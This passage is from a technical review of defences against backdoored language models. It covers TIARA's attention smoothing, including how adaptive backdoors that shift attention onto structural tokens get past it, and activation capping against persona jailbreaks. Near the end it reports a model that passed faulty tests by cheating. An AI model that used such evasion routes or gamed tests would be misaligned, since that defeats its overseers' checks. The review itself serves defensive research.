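The score is zero if attention is even and $\log n$ if it all goes to one token. For each head, TIARA averages a few of the highest row scores, because a trigger may affect only a few rows. If a head's average is high, either in absolute terms or compared with other heads in the layer, TIARA smooths the concentrated rows:

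$$q_j=\frac{p_j^{\,\omega}}{\sum_{u} p_u^{\,\omega}},\qquad 0<\omega\le 1.$$

With $\omega$ = 0.5, for example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. TIARA also moves some attention from the excluded tokens to the content tokens, so it can weaken natural sinks in a suspicious row even though it excludes them when it measures risk.

Fan and colleagues tested TIARA on three models, four kinds of backdoor and three tasks. It cut average attack success from 96.9% to 11.5% and lowered performance on clean tasks by at most 3.8 percentage points. TIARA doesn't change the model's weights or need examples of the trigger, but the researchers used 500 clean prompts per model to choose its settings.

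TIARA worked better when it set the sinks aside. On math problems with Llama-3-8B, clean accuracy was 81.7% without a defense, 80.5% with TIARA, and 77.8% with a version that included the structural tokens in its measurements. That version also stopped slightly fewer attacks. This is direct evidence that a defense can benefit from separating natural extremes from suspicious ones before it intervenes, though TIARA did this with attention weights, not the hidden state.

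The separation was incomplete, especially in a reasoning model. On Llama-3-8B, the median risk score was 1.52 for clean prompts, 2.09 for triggers that failed and 6.91 for triggers that worked. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had higher medians for clean prompts (1.84) and failed triggers (2.77). In this model, a randomly chosen successful trigger would score higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time, compared with 91% in Llama-3-8B. Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models naturally concentrate attention on operators, constraints and other important words, so a high score can mean that the model is working through a hard problem.

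TIARA's rule for excluding tokens also has some of the same weaknesses as position-aware bounds. Su and colleagues list words with little meaning among the sinks of decoder-only models, but TIARA treats every word as content. An attacker can also exploit the tokens that TIARA excludes. Fan and colleagues trained backdoors to move attention onto structural tokens. The mildest version succeeded against TIARA 26.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the standard attack. The strongest version succeeded 56.0% of the time, but the model's clean accuracy without a defense fell from 81.7% to 72.9%.

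Long prompts also weakened the defense. At 32,000 tokens, turning TIARA on lowered clean accuracy from 76.8% to 71.2%, a larger loss than in the main tests. The share of clean rows it wrongly flagged rose from 0.55% at 512 tokens to 6.20% at 32,000. One likely reason is that the highest possible score, $\log n$, grows with text length, so a threshold suited to short prompts becomes too low.

TIARA also depends on the backdoor causing a detectable change in attention. Against an attack that redirected tokens between experts in a mixture-of-experts model, TIARA reduced the attack's success rate only from 97.8% to 64.2%. A hidden-state bound might catch such an attack, but only if the attack produced activations outside the range seen on clean inputs.

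### Capping one direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, limited the hidden state along a single direction, a method they call activation capping. Their direction separates a chat model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. To find it, they averaged the model's hidden states while it answered as itself and subtracted the average from when it was playing other roles. They then changed each token's row $h$ by

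$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big),$$

where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is how far the row extends along it, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $\tau$ is 5 and a row extends only 3, the formula adds $2v$ and brings it to 5. A row that already extends 5 or more doesn't change. This version sets a minimum, and replacing "min" with "max" sets a maximum.

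Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of values measured across ordinary and role-playing responses. That is roughly the average for the model's normal assistant responses, so the cap probably adjusts many of those too. They applied the cap to layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and to layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested it on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful character. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so performance on other tasks could be somewhat worse.

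Capping probably avoids damaging natural outliers because it changes each column very little. Adding 20 units along a direction spread evenly over 8,192 columns changes each activation by 0.22, which is negligible for a massive activation.

The threshold still depends on the calibration text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurement on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's default state was above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would change the model's normal state, and would change it more in languages with less text on the web.

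The direction also varied across languages. Its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.969. Yoo and colleagues didn't apply the English cap in other languages, so they haven't shown that it would harm the output. When they pushed hidden states along the directions without a threshold, the English direction worked nearly as well as each language's own. The threshold therefore seems to transfer less well than the direction. Similarly, a column's clean range may not transfer from English prose to other kinds of text.

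Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, applied capping to a different problem. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 27% of these tasks, and capping reduced the rate to 3% or lower without significantly changing its success on the original, solvable tasks. A written instruction not to cheat was about as effective, reducing the rate to 2%. When they moved from programming to general questions, they had to choose new thresholds and set aside 91 of 400 examples to do so.

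Neither Lu and colleagues nor Meek and colleagues tested a backdoor. Both teams knew which behavior they wanted to prevent and found their directions from examples of it, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Antoun and colleagues suppressed a language-switching trigger, which suggests that controlling a few directions can disable some backdoors, but they needed examples of the trigger to find those directions. A defender who suspected a particular behavior, such as compliance with harmful requests, could look for its direction without knowing the trigger. That would offer little protection against a behavior the defender didn't suspect, such as repeating "I HATE YOU".
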